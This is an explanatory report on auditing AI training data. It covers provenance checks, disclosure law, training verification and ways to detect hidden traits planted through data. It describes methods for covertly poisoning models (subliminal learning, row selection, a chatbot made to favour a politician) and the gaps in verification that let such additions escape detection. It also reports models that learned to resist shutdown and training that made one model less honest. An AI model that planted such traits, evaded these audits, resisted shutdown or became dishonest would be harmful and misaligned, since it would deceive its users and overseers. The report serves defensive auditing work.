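Hiding the questions roughly quadruples the number of answers the company must falsify. Because the list is also twice as long, the chance that any one known case exposes the company only doubles. This helps when the gap is large, as with COMPAS, but is of little use for the hate speech data, where the gap is under one percentage point and the smaller group makes up 8% of the list. These percentages come from formulas, not from trials with real companies, and they assume the company has an 80% chance of missing each known case.

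An auditor is more likely to catch false figures if the known cases are chosen carefully. A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B has to report 60 of group B's 580 refusals as approvals to reach a ratio of 0.8. If the auditor knows the true answers to 50 cases picked at random from all 2,000, the chance that at least one is among the 60 falsified cases is 78%. If the auditor instead knows 20 people in group B whom the lender refused, the chance is 89%, provided that the lender can't tell which 20 they are. Refusal letters from members of the group that may be facing bias are therefore more useful to an auditor than a larger random collection of decisions.

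## Data provenance: checking where the data came from and what was removed

Paired tests and approval counts can show that the lender's model turns group B away, but they can't show that the training file is the reason. For that, a reviewer has to find out how the file came to contain 8,800 loans. The lender's ledger, in which its accounts department records every loan and payment, still lists all 10,000:

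| | Ledger | Training file | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 7,200 | 7,200 | 100% |
| Group A, defaulted | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Group B, repaid | 1,800 | 600 | 33% |
| Group B, defaulted | 200 | 200 | 100% |

If the lender had lost 1,200 records at random, about 216 of them would have been group B's repaid loans. All 1,200 were, so random loss of individual records can't explain the gap, although a faulty transfer that dropped one kind of account still could. Comparing the ledger with the file also works if nobody recorded group membership. In the version where every deletion comes from one district, the ledger has 1,800 repaid loans for that district and the file has 600, while the other districts are complete.

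A reviewer could not detect any of this from the file alone. They might notice gaps in the loan numbers, but a builder can easily justify removing those numbers because they predict nothing. The reviewer needs a record from before the curation, preferably one the curator couldn't edit. The ledger qualifies if the accounts department controls it, and bank statements or reports to credit bureaus might also work. If the data team supplies both the "original" and the final file, a match between them is weak evidence that nothing was removed.

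### Sources, filters, labels and weights

Besides deleting, relabelling or repeatedly counting loans, the lender could raise group B's default rate to 25% by buying extra defaults from elsewhere. Each method leaves its evidence in a different place:

| Change | False records in the file | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 1,200 repaid loans | None | Ledger, deletion log |
| Relabel 300 repaid loans as defaults | 300 | Payment histories |
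| Count each default three times | None | Training code |
| Add 400 defaulted group B loans bought from another lender | None | List of sources, purchase contract |

Besides checking the records in the dataset, a provenance reviewer lists every source and asks why the builder chose it. The reviewer then reruns the filters (the rules for excluding records) and counts how many records each one removes from each group. A routine-looking filter such as "drop accounts closed before 2022" could remove mostly repaid loans.

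Labelling instructions also need checking. If staff call a loan a default after 30 days of missed payments in one district and after 90 days everywhere else, that district's default rate will look worse even though every label follows the instructions. The weights, which set how much each example counts in training, may appear only in the code.

The reviewer can use saved versions to find the step at which the loans disappeared. An outsider can hold the hash of each version to guard against a builder replacing it later. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The lender could send its supervisor a hash of the loan records every month without revealing the records.

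This kind of review could also expose the method Aden-Ali and colleagues used to give language models hidden traits, which was to train them on selected rows of a dataset. The selected rows look ordinary, but the script that scored them contains an instruction describing the trait. If the builder has deleted the script, a reviewer with the original dataset can at least see which rows are missing.

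### What the file can show by itself

Some statistics can reveal signs of bias without an outside record. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues damaged the training data in seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones.

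The last four columns below show the gap between groups in the share of deserving people the model accepts. Proxy strength is how well the permitted inputs predict group membership, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and trait | Proxy strength | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of good outcomes flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
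| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Removing the entire group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, which included the Adult data twice, once for sex and once for marital status. False labels widened it far more, especially where proxies were strong, presumably because a model can only learn to treat a group differently if it can identify the group's members. In six of the eight comparisons, the average gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was kept with a fifth of the good outcomes falsely labeled, though most of those differences were within the margin of error.

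Deleting loans can still do harm. Ceccon and colleagues removed members of the group at random, which barely changes its mix of outcomes. If the lender deleted 1,200 of group B's 2,000 loans at random, about 720 repaid loans and 80 defaults would remain, and the default rate would still be about 10%. The culprit in the lending example deleted only repaid loans, which has the same effect on the default rate as flipping 300 of the 1,800 good outcomes (17%) to defaults. The nearest comparison in the table is therefore the column for flipped labels.

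Ceccon and colleagues also propose a measure for each kind of damage. For underrepresentation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the file from the other group's. The lender's deletion raises the difference from 0.60 to 0.82, but a reviewer can't call 0.82 suspicious without knowing how many group B borrowers the file should contain.

Their measure for false labels is more interesting here. The reviewer trains a model on part of the file and shows it pairs of people from the rest, one who repaid and one who defaulted. The reviewer checks how often the model ranks the repayer higher when the repayer is from group A and the defaulter is from group B, then swaps the groups. Suppose a permitted input reveals group membership exactly and nothing else predicts repayment. With the complete file, everyone gets the same score and the two results are equal. After the deletion, the model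 ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B, so it ranks the repayer higher in every pair when the repayer is from group A and in none when the repayer is from group B. Their measure averages the difference between the two results with a comparison inside each group, which gives 0 before the deletion and 0.5 after it.

The measure would react strongly to the deletion, but just as strongly to an honest file from a town where a quarter of group B really had defaulted. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish distorted data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they give no thresholds for what counts as too much. The measure would also miss the lender who counts defaults three times, because a reviewer who trains on the file alone wouldn't apply the secret weights. These statistics are useful for deciding which files to compare with a ledger,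 but they don't replace the comparison.

### Datasheets

A datasheet is a standard document that accompanies a dataset and describes where it came from, what it contains and what its makers did to it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. One question on the datasheet is whether the makers kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version, which a reviewer of the lender's file needs to know.

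Volunteer researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative have tried to reconstruct dataset histories after the fact. They audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that over 70% had no licence listed on popular hosting sites. Licences are among the easier facts to record, so a reviewer shouldn't expect much from public descriptions of filters and deletions.

A datasheet is also only the builder's own account. A careless lender might write "we removed closed accounts from four branches", which a reviewer could follow up, but a dishonest lender would write that it had removed duplicates. Even a false claim has some value, because it gives an investigator something specific to disprove.

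### What the law makes visible in December 2026

The European Union has detailed rules on training data, but the ones that would cover the lender don't apply yet. The EU's AI Act classes credit assessment as a high-risk use, and the duties for this category were to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay.

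Once the duties take effect, the builder of a high-risk system will have to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of its data, look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps in the data, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The required documents, listed on the Commission's *Annex IV* page, include datasheets describing where the data came from and how the builder obtained and selected it. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for these documents.

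Borrowers won't see any of this, but the supervising authority gets full access to the training data as far as its work requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. For a bank's lending model, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. However, the access covers data sets "used for the development" of the system, and the lender could argue that it never used the 1,200 loans it deleted. The supervisor would then have to rely on the documents about selection, or on its separate powers over banks, to obtain the ledger. It can demand source code only after checks on the data and documents have proved insufficient, which helps a builder who hid the bias in the weights.

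Reviewers also need to know who belongs to which group. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets builders process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Builders may not pass the data to other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. After that, investigators may have no way to tell which applicants the bias had affected.

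Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that models already on the market had until 2027 to comply, and that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline".

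California's AB 2013 also requires public summaries, but only for generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content. It applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, and it covers 12 categories of information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). One category is whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data. The summaries are high-level, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

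xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 but had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

| Duty | In force in December 2026 | What it makes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, from 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring | Training data and documents on their selection | Supervisors |
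| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with extra time for older models | Summary of training content | The public |
| AB 2013, generative AI | Yes | Summary in 12 categories | The public |

Neither law yet requires the lender to show anyone its training file. A chatbot company that selected 5,000 innocent-looking conversations to make its model favour one politician could publish accurate summaries under both laws without revealing this.

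### Working out the contents from outside

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a private training file by querying the model. If the lender's model returns a risk score instead of a yes or no, an auditor can compare group B's scores with its true default rate from a credit bureau and see that the scores are too high, much as Bias Scan does. But all four changes in the earlier table produce the same scores, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the lender deleted loans, relabelled them, weighted them or bought more.

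Another method, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training file. Many models predict examples from their training slightly better than similar examples they haven't seen. Borrowers who repaid in full could ask an auditor to check the model for signs of their loans, and if hundreds of group B's repaid loans left no trace, that would suggest they had been deleted. The test would fail on the lender's model, which gives everyone with the same details the same score, whether or not their own loan was in the file. It works better on large models that memorise a lot, but even then, finding no trace may only mean that the model didn't memorise that record.

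Auditors can also estimate a training file's overall composition with a technique called property inference. They train many comparison models on files of known composition, some with a 10% default rate for group B and others with 25%, and learn which output patterns distinguish the two sets of models. Then they check which set the suspect model resembles. This requires similar data and a fair idea of how the builder trained the model.

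A language model's tokenizer can provide evidence about its training data. Developers build the tokenizer before training, and it splits text into the pieces that the model reads. The usual method repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces, so the order of the merges reflects how often those pairs occurred. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) worked backwards from that order and estimated that 39% of the text used to build the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o was in languages other than English. However, a developer can build the tokenizer from different text than the model later learns from, and a few thousand selected conversations wouldn't show up in percentages this broad.

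### Is the disclosed file the one the builder used?

Even if a supervisor gets access, the lender could hand over the wrong file. The complete set of 10,000 loans, for example, would match the ledger perfectly. The supervisor can check the file by retraining the model on it, which takes seconds for a model this small. A model trained on the complete file would accept group B, while the lender's model refuses it, so the mismatch would show that the lender had lied about the file.

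Retraining a large language model to check its training data costs far too much. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose checking the training run in pieces instead. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

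The check starts before training, when the developer has to give up control over two choices that a cheat could exploit, the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. The developer computes a hash $H(d_i)$ of every record, joins the hashes together with a short random number $r$ and takes the hash of the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ \dots \circ H(d_n)\circ r\big)$$

A public program then turns $s$ into the initial parameters and the order of the training records. Changing one character in one record produces a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset therefore can't realistically find a second dataset that would lead to the same checkpoints.

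The verifier next checks that the checkpoints fit the claimed data, using a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in how models memorise. Let $L(d,W)$ be how badly the model with parameters $W$ predicts a record $d$. Its memorisation of that record is

$$M(d,W) = \text{average of } L(d',W) \text{ over unseen records } d' \;-\; L(d,W)$$

On average, this is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record, and then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or made one by averaging two real ones, the peak is missing. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the records to check for the peak.

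A related test checks whether the developer secretly left out data it claims to have used. For each stretch of training, the verifier measures how much the model's memorisation of each record rose, then sets a threshold that 10% of unseen records fall below. If the model trained on all the claimed records, hardly any of them will fall below it. If 6% do, at most 60% (6/10) of the claimed records for that stretch were missing, and if 1% do, at most 10% were. These are upper limits, so a high one is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that anything was missing.

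To check a suspicious stretch of training, the verifier repeats it from the checkpoint at its start and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of small variations in hardware, so the verifier sets a tolerance. An unusually large change between checkpoints is another reason to repeat a stretch, because such changes occur when a developer has joined two different training runs together, for example to hide what the model learned early in the second run.

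Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and looked for the same memorisation pattern in models with up to a billion parameters. When they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a stretch of training, the test consistently distinguished these cases from honest training. The new checks added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches that the verifier repeats.

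The method is weakest against undisclosed additions, because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a record without knowing that it exists. In one trial, adding 5% computer code to a single stretch of ordinary web text caused a visible jump between checkpoints, and repeating that stretch confirmed it. But Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect planted backdoors. A developer could therefore probably add a few hundred examples favouring one politician without being detected. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows those data in advance.

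### Proofs that keep the data secret

Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the whole dataset and the model, which a company may refuse to allow. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data or the model. The developer first commits to a dataset and a model, using something like a hash, and then proves that running the agreed training program on that dataset produces that model. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and the chance that a dishonest one could get a false claim accepted is negligible.

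An auditor can also ask questions about the committed data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that lets the auditor choose any calculation. The developer then returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The lender's auditor could ask for group B's default rate and get 25%, without seeing any borrower's details. Another system in the survey, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint.

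The drawback is that proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. According to the survey, training is orders of magnitude more complex than running a finished model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed more than ten minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps. Even at ten minutes a step, proving that training would take over four months, and GPT-2 has 12 times as many parameters as the image model. GPT-2 is itself small by current standards.

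*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers guarantees for large language models, including that a developer can't substitute other parameters or claim a score on public text that the committed model doesn't reach. By itself, such a score gives little information about a private training file.

Secure hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement containing hashes of the code, the data and the result. The chip trains the model at close to normal speed, without having to compute a demanding proof. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the builder, who has physical access to the machine, can't extract the signing key.

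### A valid proof of a doctored file

Suppose the lender deletes the 1,200 loans, commits to the remaining 8,800 and trains its model honestly on them. Every check on the training will pass, because the lender did train on the file it committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider can "freely choose or forge the committed dataset", and relies on trusted sources, external authentication or additional proofs to establish that the data is authentic.

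The lender would therefore have to make its commitment before anyone curates the data. If it sends a hash of the ledger to its supervisor each month, it can't later deny that the 1,200 loans existed. It could then declare its filters and prove that it applied them and nothing else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar scheme for language models. The proof fails if the developer swaps in an example that the declared policy doesn't allow, exceeds a quota or skips a training step.

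With all of this in place, an auditor could show that a filter for closed accounts at four branches removed 1,200 loans, all of them repaid loans to group B, and that the model was trained on what was left. The evidence would be the same whether an employee chose those branches because their records were unreliable or because of who borrowed there. To tell which, an investigator has to ask whether the employee could have foreseen what the model would learn from the remaining data, and look for emails or minutes that explain the choice.

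## Reading the training data for hidden effects

An auditor who has the lender's training file, and proof that the lender trained its model on that file alone, can fairly easily work out what the model will learn. If the auditor counts defaults by group and district and finds a rate of 25% in one place and 10% everywhere else, they can tell whom the model will refuse. A set of example conversations for a chatbot has nothing as easy to count. An auditor could read 5,000 of them, find every one accurate and harmless, and still not know that a model trained on them will favour one politician.

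### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. The researchers gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that these students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that behaved badly also passed on bad behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

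Lists of numbers would look odd in a chatbot's training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary English. As teachers, they used copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They told some teachers to love a particular animal and gave others no instruction. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal. They trained each student model on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question.

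In a harsher version, the sentences insulted the animal the teacher loved, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students chose the animal when their teacher loved it than when their teacher had no instruction.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
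| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student model can acquire a preference for dolphins from training on thousands of accurate paraphrases of complaints about dolphins. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain this, because the preference didn't increase in students trained on paraphrases of the same complaints from a teacher model given no instruction. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the researchers relied mainly on other models to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

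*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared the internal activity of teacher and student models and found that students imitate their teachers in fine detail, not at the level of broad concepts. Reading the training data for its meaning may therefore fail to reveal hidden effects.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect has occurred reliably only when teacher and student start from the same parameters. A company that trains a model on text from an earlier copy of that model is therefore more exposed than one that buys text written by an unrelated model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a study in which the trait disappeared when testers used a different standing instruction from the one used in training, so an auditor who doesn't test a chatbot with its training instruction could miss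 the trait.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of parameters added to the model. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts strengthened the effect without LoRA by training only the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. The effect therefore depends on the training method, but LoRA doesn't seem to be essential.

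A builder who wants to hide a bias can have another model write or reword the examples so that a reader finds nothing to object to. It may then be most useful for a reviewer to ask which model wrote the text and what instruction it had at the time. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced them.

### How well experts predict the effect

Ye and colleagues tested whether people who build AI systems can predict how a dataset will affect a model. They showed 25 machine-learning researchers datasets of about 150 prompts and answers. The datasets resembled ordinary training data, but training on each had given a small language model an unrelated habit, such as resisting shutdown, talking as though it lived in the nineteenth century or steering people towards academic careers. For each dataset, the researchers tried to identify the habit from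 a list of eight.

Everyone also got one dataset that displayed its habit openly. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who failed to spot it. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. After the study, the researchers discovered that all 64 had produced at least one habit besides the intended one, so they accepted as correct any habit that the data had produced. That raised the score for guessing from one in eight to about one in two.

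| Answer counted as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any habit the data produced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| The intended habit only | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The 86% scored by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is less impressive than it looks, because about 23 of those percentage points came from credit for a fallback answer. When it missed the intended habit, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", a habit that 43 of the 64 datasets had also produced. Ye and colleagues believe that training on these datasets simply made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. Someone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time, without reading any of the data, would have scored at least 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score.

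The lower row of the table is therefore more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol found the intended habit far more often than chance, so the examples contained usable clues. The researchers beat chance by about 8 points, with a 95% interval about 14 points wide, which is weak evidence that they could read those clues. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, however, so they tended to know when they were guessing.

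Participants also worked quickly, with a median time of 2.6 minutes per dataset. In about two thirds of cases, they looked only at the ten examples on the first screen. An auditor who had a week and could analyze the data by computer might do better. In other respects the test was easier than a real review, because participants had a list of eight possible answers and knew that one was right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed a larger collection of 6,575 datasets without such a list. It could name up to four effects for each dataset, and its best guess fully matched the intended effect for only 19% of them.

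The study doesn't measure false alarms. Every dataset had an effect, and the models that took the multiple-choice test could not choose "none of these", because they had chosen it too often in an early experiment. An auditor who reviews a hundred datasets with no deliberate bias needs to know how many a reader would wrongly flag.

Other reasons for caution are that the datasets were artificial and tiny by industry standards, the habits were often weak, and language models judged whether the habits had appeared. In a follow-up with 540 datasets, only 66% produced the intended habit again when the researchers repeated the training. However, 72% of the datasets in the original collection affected all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. The effects therefore seem to come largely from the data, so a better way of reading it could in principle predict them.

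These results also give an accused builder a defense. If specialists can barely predict what a dataset will do, a company that chose one for its effect can say that nobody could have foreseen that effect, and the dataset alone won't prove otherwise.

### The training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest

The accidental case that Ye and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of that model. The previous model, Opus 4.7, received business-skills training that was also meant to make it harder for hostile AI agents to exploit, but the training made it less honest. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after discovering the side effect.

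The company Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 in a simulated retail business and found no clear instances of the worrying behaviour that other recent system cards had described. However, scammers fooled the new model more easily, and it negotiated poorer deals. Training that improves a model in the intended way can thus make it worse in another, and a developer who tests only the intended skill will miss this.

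Leaving out the suspect training and testing the next model resembles restoring the lender's deleted loans and retraining, but it provides weaker evidence. Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and the system card reports no experiment in which only the business training changed. Anthropic monitors how different parts of training affect behaviour, so it may have had better evidence than it published. Ye and colleagues call the cause a dataset, whereas Anthropic refers only to "training", which could include practice tasks as well as written examples.

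According to Ye and colleagues, the problem was discovered only after Opus 4.7's release. Anthropic had the complete training data, full access to the model and strong reasons to want an honest product. An outside auditor would normally have neither the data nor full access, and the builder might want the problem to stay hidden.

### Recovering a hidden instruction with SALVE

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out suspicious examples failed even when the defenders knew what to look for. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, instead searches for a written instruction that would explain all the examples together.

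Suppose a hidden instruction makes a model write even numbers 52% of the time instead of 50%. If an auditor sees 100 numbers and 52 are even, that result is only about 1.08 times as probable with the instruction as without it. If the auditor sees 10,000 numbers and 5,200 are even, the result is about 3,000 times as probable with the instruction. A person could not detect this bias from a single number or by reading ten examples.

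The general argument uses the same idea. Let $s^*$ be the hidden instruction, and let the model write an answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ while following it. For any other instruction $s$, the auditor can calculate how badly the model predicts those answers when it follows $s$:

$$L(s) = \text{average of } -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

With unlimited data, this equals

$$L(s) = L(s^*) + \text{average of } D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

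where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets are identical. No instruction can therefore beat the real one. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the model, no other instruction can tie with it. In principle, an auditor could try every possible instruction and keep the one with the lowest $L$.

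There are far too many possible instructions for that, so SALVE takes a shortcut:

1. It replaces the words of the instruction with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, in the form that the model uses internally for pieces of text. It leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts these numbers little by little until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. Words don't allow such small adjustments. The result, called a soft prompt, works as an instruction but is unreadable.
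2. It leaves the soft prompt in place and asks the same model to state its instructions in plain language. This works surprisingly often, but the model sometimes gives a bland answer about being a helpful assistant or just repeats the question.
3. It therefore builds the answer one sentence at a time. It keeps four drafts, generates 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 extended drafts as instructions on 256 examples from the dataset. The four that predict those examples best go into the next round. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the best draft it has found, whatever its length.

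Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists written by a model instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran it five times on each dataset of 10,000 examples, and 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. One described an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love for cats.

The researchers compared SALVE with several other methods. In OPRO, a language model reads examples and proposes instructions over many rounds, and each instruction receives a score. GBDA adjusts a weighted mixture of words until it predicts the data well. LARGO, on which SALVE builds, also has the model describe a soft prompt, but then repeats the process starting from that description.

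| Instruction | Prediction error $L$ | Runs naming the animal | How often the model then chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Found by OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| The real hidden instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |

OPRO and six other methods that search for words directly never named the animal. OPRO's instructions were readable but predicted the data worse than no instruction did, which suggests that its language model had found nothing useful in the numbers. GBDA's instructions predicted the data nearly as well as SALVE's but were gibberish. LARGO scored 17 out of 20, and a simpler version of SALVE that generates many complete descriptions and keeps the best scored 18. Both results are practically the same as SALVE's, so its success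 in this test comes mostly from having the model describe a soft prompt. The sentence-by-sentence search added little here, though it helped in some other tests.

SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had almost no effect on the students. Two of Meta's Llama models barely changed their preferences after the usual training, but the preference appeared when Hu and colleagues trained them differently. So finding a hidden instruction in the data doesn't show that the finished model follows it. And even if a model tests clean, its training data may not be safe for another developer who trains differently.

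### SALVE on real preference data

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which each record has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Hu and colleagues used the row-selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to pick 25,000 records from a public collection of 740,000 that would encourage either flattery or hostility towards humans. They confirmed that training on the selected records strengthened the intended trait, including in models unrelated to the one used to score the records.

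They then ran SALVE three times on each of five models, using the selected records, and did the same with randomly chosen records as a control. A language model that hadn't been told the trait read each recovered instruction and predicted five changes in behaviour, and another model judged whether any prediction was right. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced an instruction that usually led to a correct prediction. The random records almost always gave generic instructions and scores near zero, which shows that SALVE doesn't find flattery or malice in just any records it is given.

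The recovered text can be strange. One instruction for the flattery data called for only compliments but also warned about being very judgmental about carbs, and another for the hostility data switched into Chinese. Hu and colleagues attribute such passages to inventions or quirks of the model that describes the soft prompt. They knew which trait to expect, so they could ignore the irrelevant text. An auditor who didn't know the trait would have to decide which of three odd paragraphs to believe, and should then check by training a copy of the model and testing it for the suspected trait.

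SALVE could partly make up for a deleted selection script, because the selected rows may be enough to recover something close to the script's instruction. However, SALVE can produce a best-fitting instruction for any dataset, including one that nobody manipulated. Its output summarizes what the data encourage, so it would be a mistake to present it in court as something the builder wrote.

The proof assumes unlimited examples, unfiltered answers from the model, and use of the same model that wrote them. Real data break these assumptions, and even the animal experiments filtered the answers. A related proof for preference data covers a version of the method that turns the row-selection scores into graded labels, but the experiment just kept the highest-scoring records.

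Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect. They recovered traits from mixtures of biased and unrelated data, but a single instruction can capture much less than a full round of training. It may therefore capture only the most prominent effect, which in a large customer service dataset would probably be politeness. They suggest dividing the data into parts and finding an instruction for each, which might expose a smaller bias.

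### Screening data through a model's internals

SALVE turns the hidden effect into words. Other methods look directly at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Chen and colleagues introduced one such tool, persona vectors, in 2025. To make one for flattery, researchers record a model's activations while it flatters people and again while it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

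$$v = \bar h_{\text{flattering}} - \bar h_{\text{not flattering}}$$

The result is a direction in the model's internal activity. Before anyone trains on a dataset, an auditor can run it through the model and measure how far the activations lean in that direction. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors among the tools researchers could adapt to predict side effects. There is some reason to expect the method to work on subliminal data too, because *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites research in which adding a single direction closely reproduced the change in a student model's preferences.

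Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start from the dataset instead of the trait. They run every example through an untrained copy of the model, meaning one that has not yet seen the data, and average the activations at the last piece of text in each. They then ask the model ordinary questions while adding a multiple of that average to its activations:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h_{\text{data}}$$

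If the model starts to prefer pandas, training on the dataset may have the same effect. Wang and colleagues tried this on four datasets that had passed checks by both people and language models for any sign of the planted preference. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing in any of them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba:

| Planted preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
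|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but would have led an auditor to expect a mild preference, when the model's preference became extremely strong. The fourth looks badly wrong, but the planted data may not have caused the fall in the preference for New York. Training on ordinary data reduced that preference even further, to 0.8%, so any training of this kind seems to have had that effect. An auditor therefore needs to compare the model with one trained on ordinary data as well as with the untrained model.

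Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values for $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the data influence the model. A real auditor would have to choose that value without knowing the answer. Every example in their datasets was biased, and they left mixed datasets to future work. Perhaps most importantly, they asked about pandas because they already knew the bias involved pandas. If a builder had planted a preference for one mortgage company, questions about animals would not reveal it.

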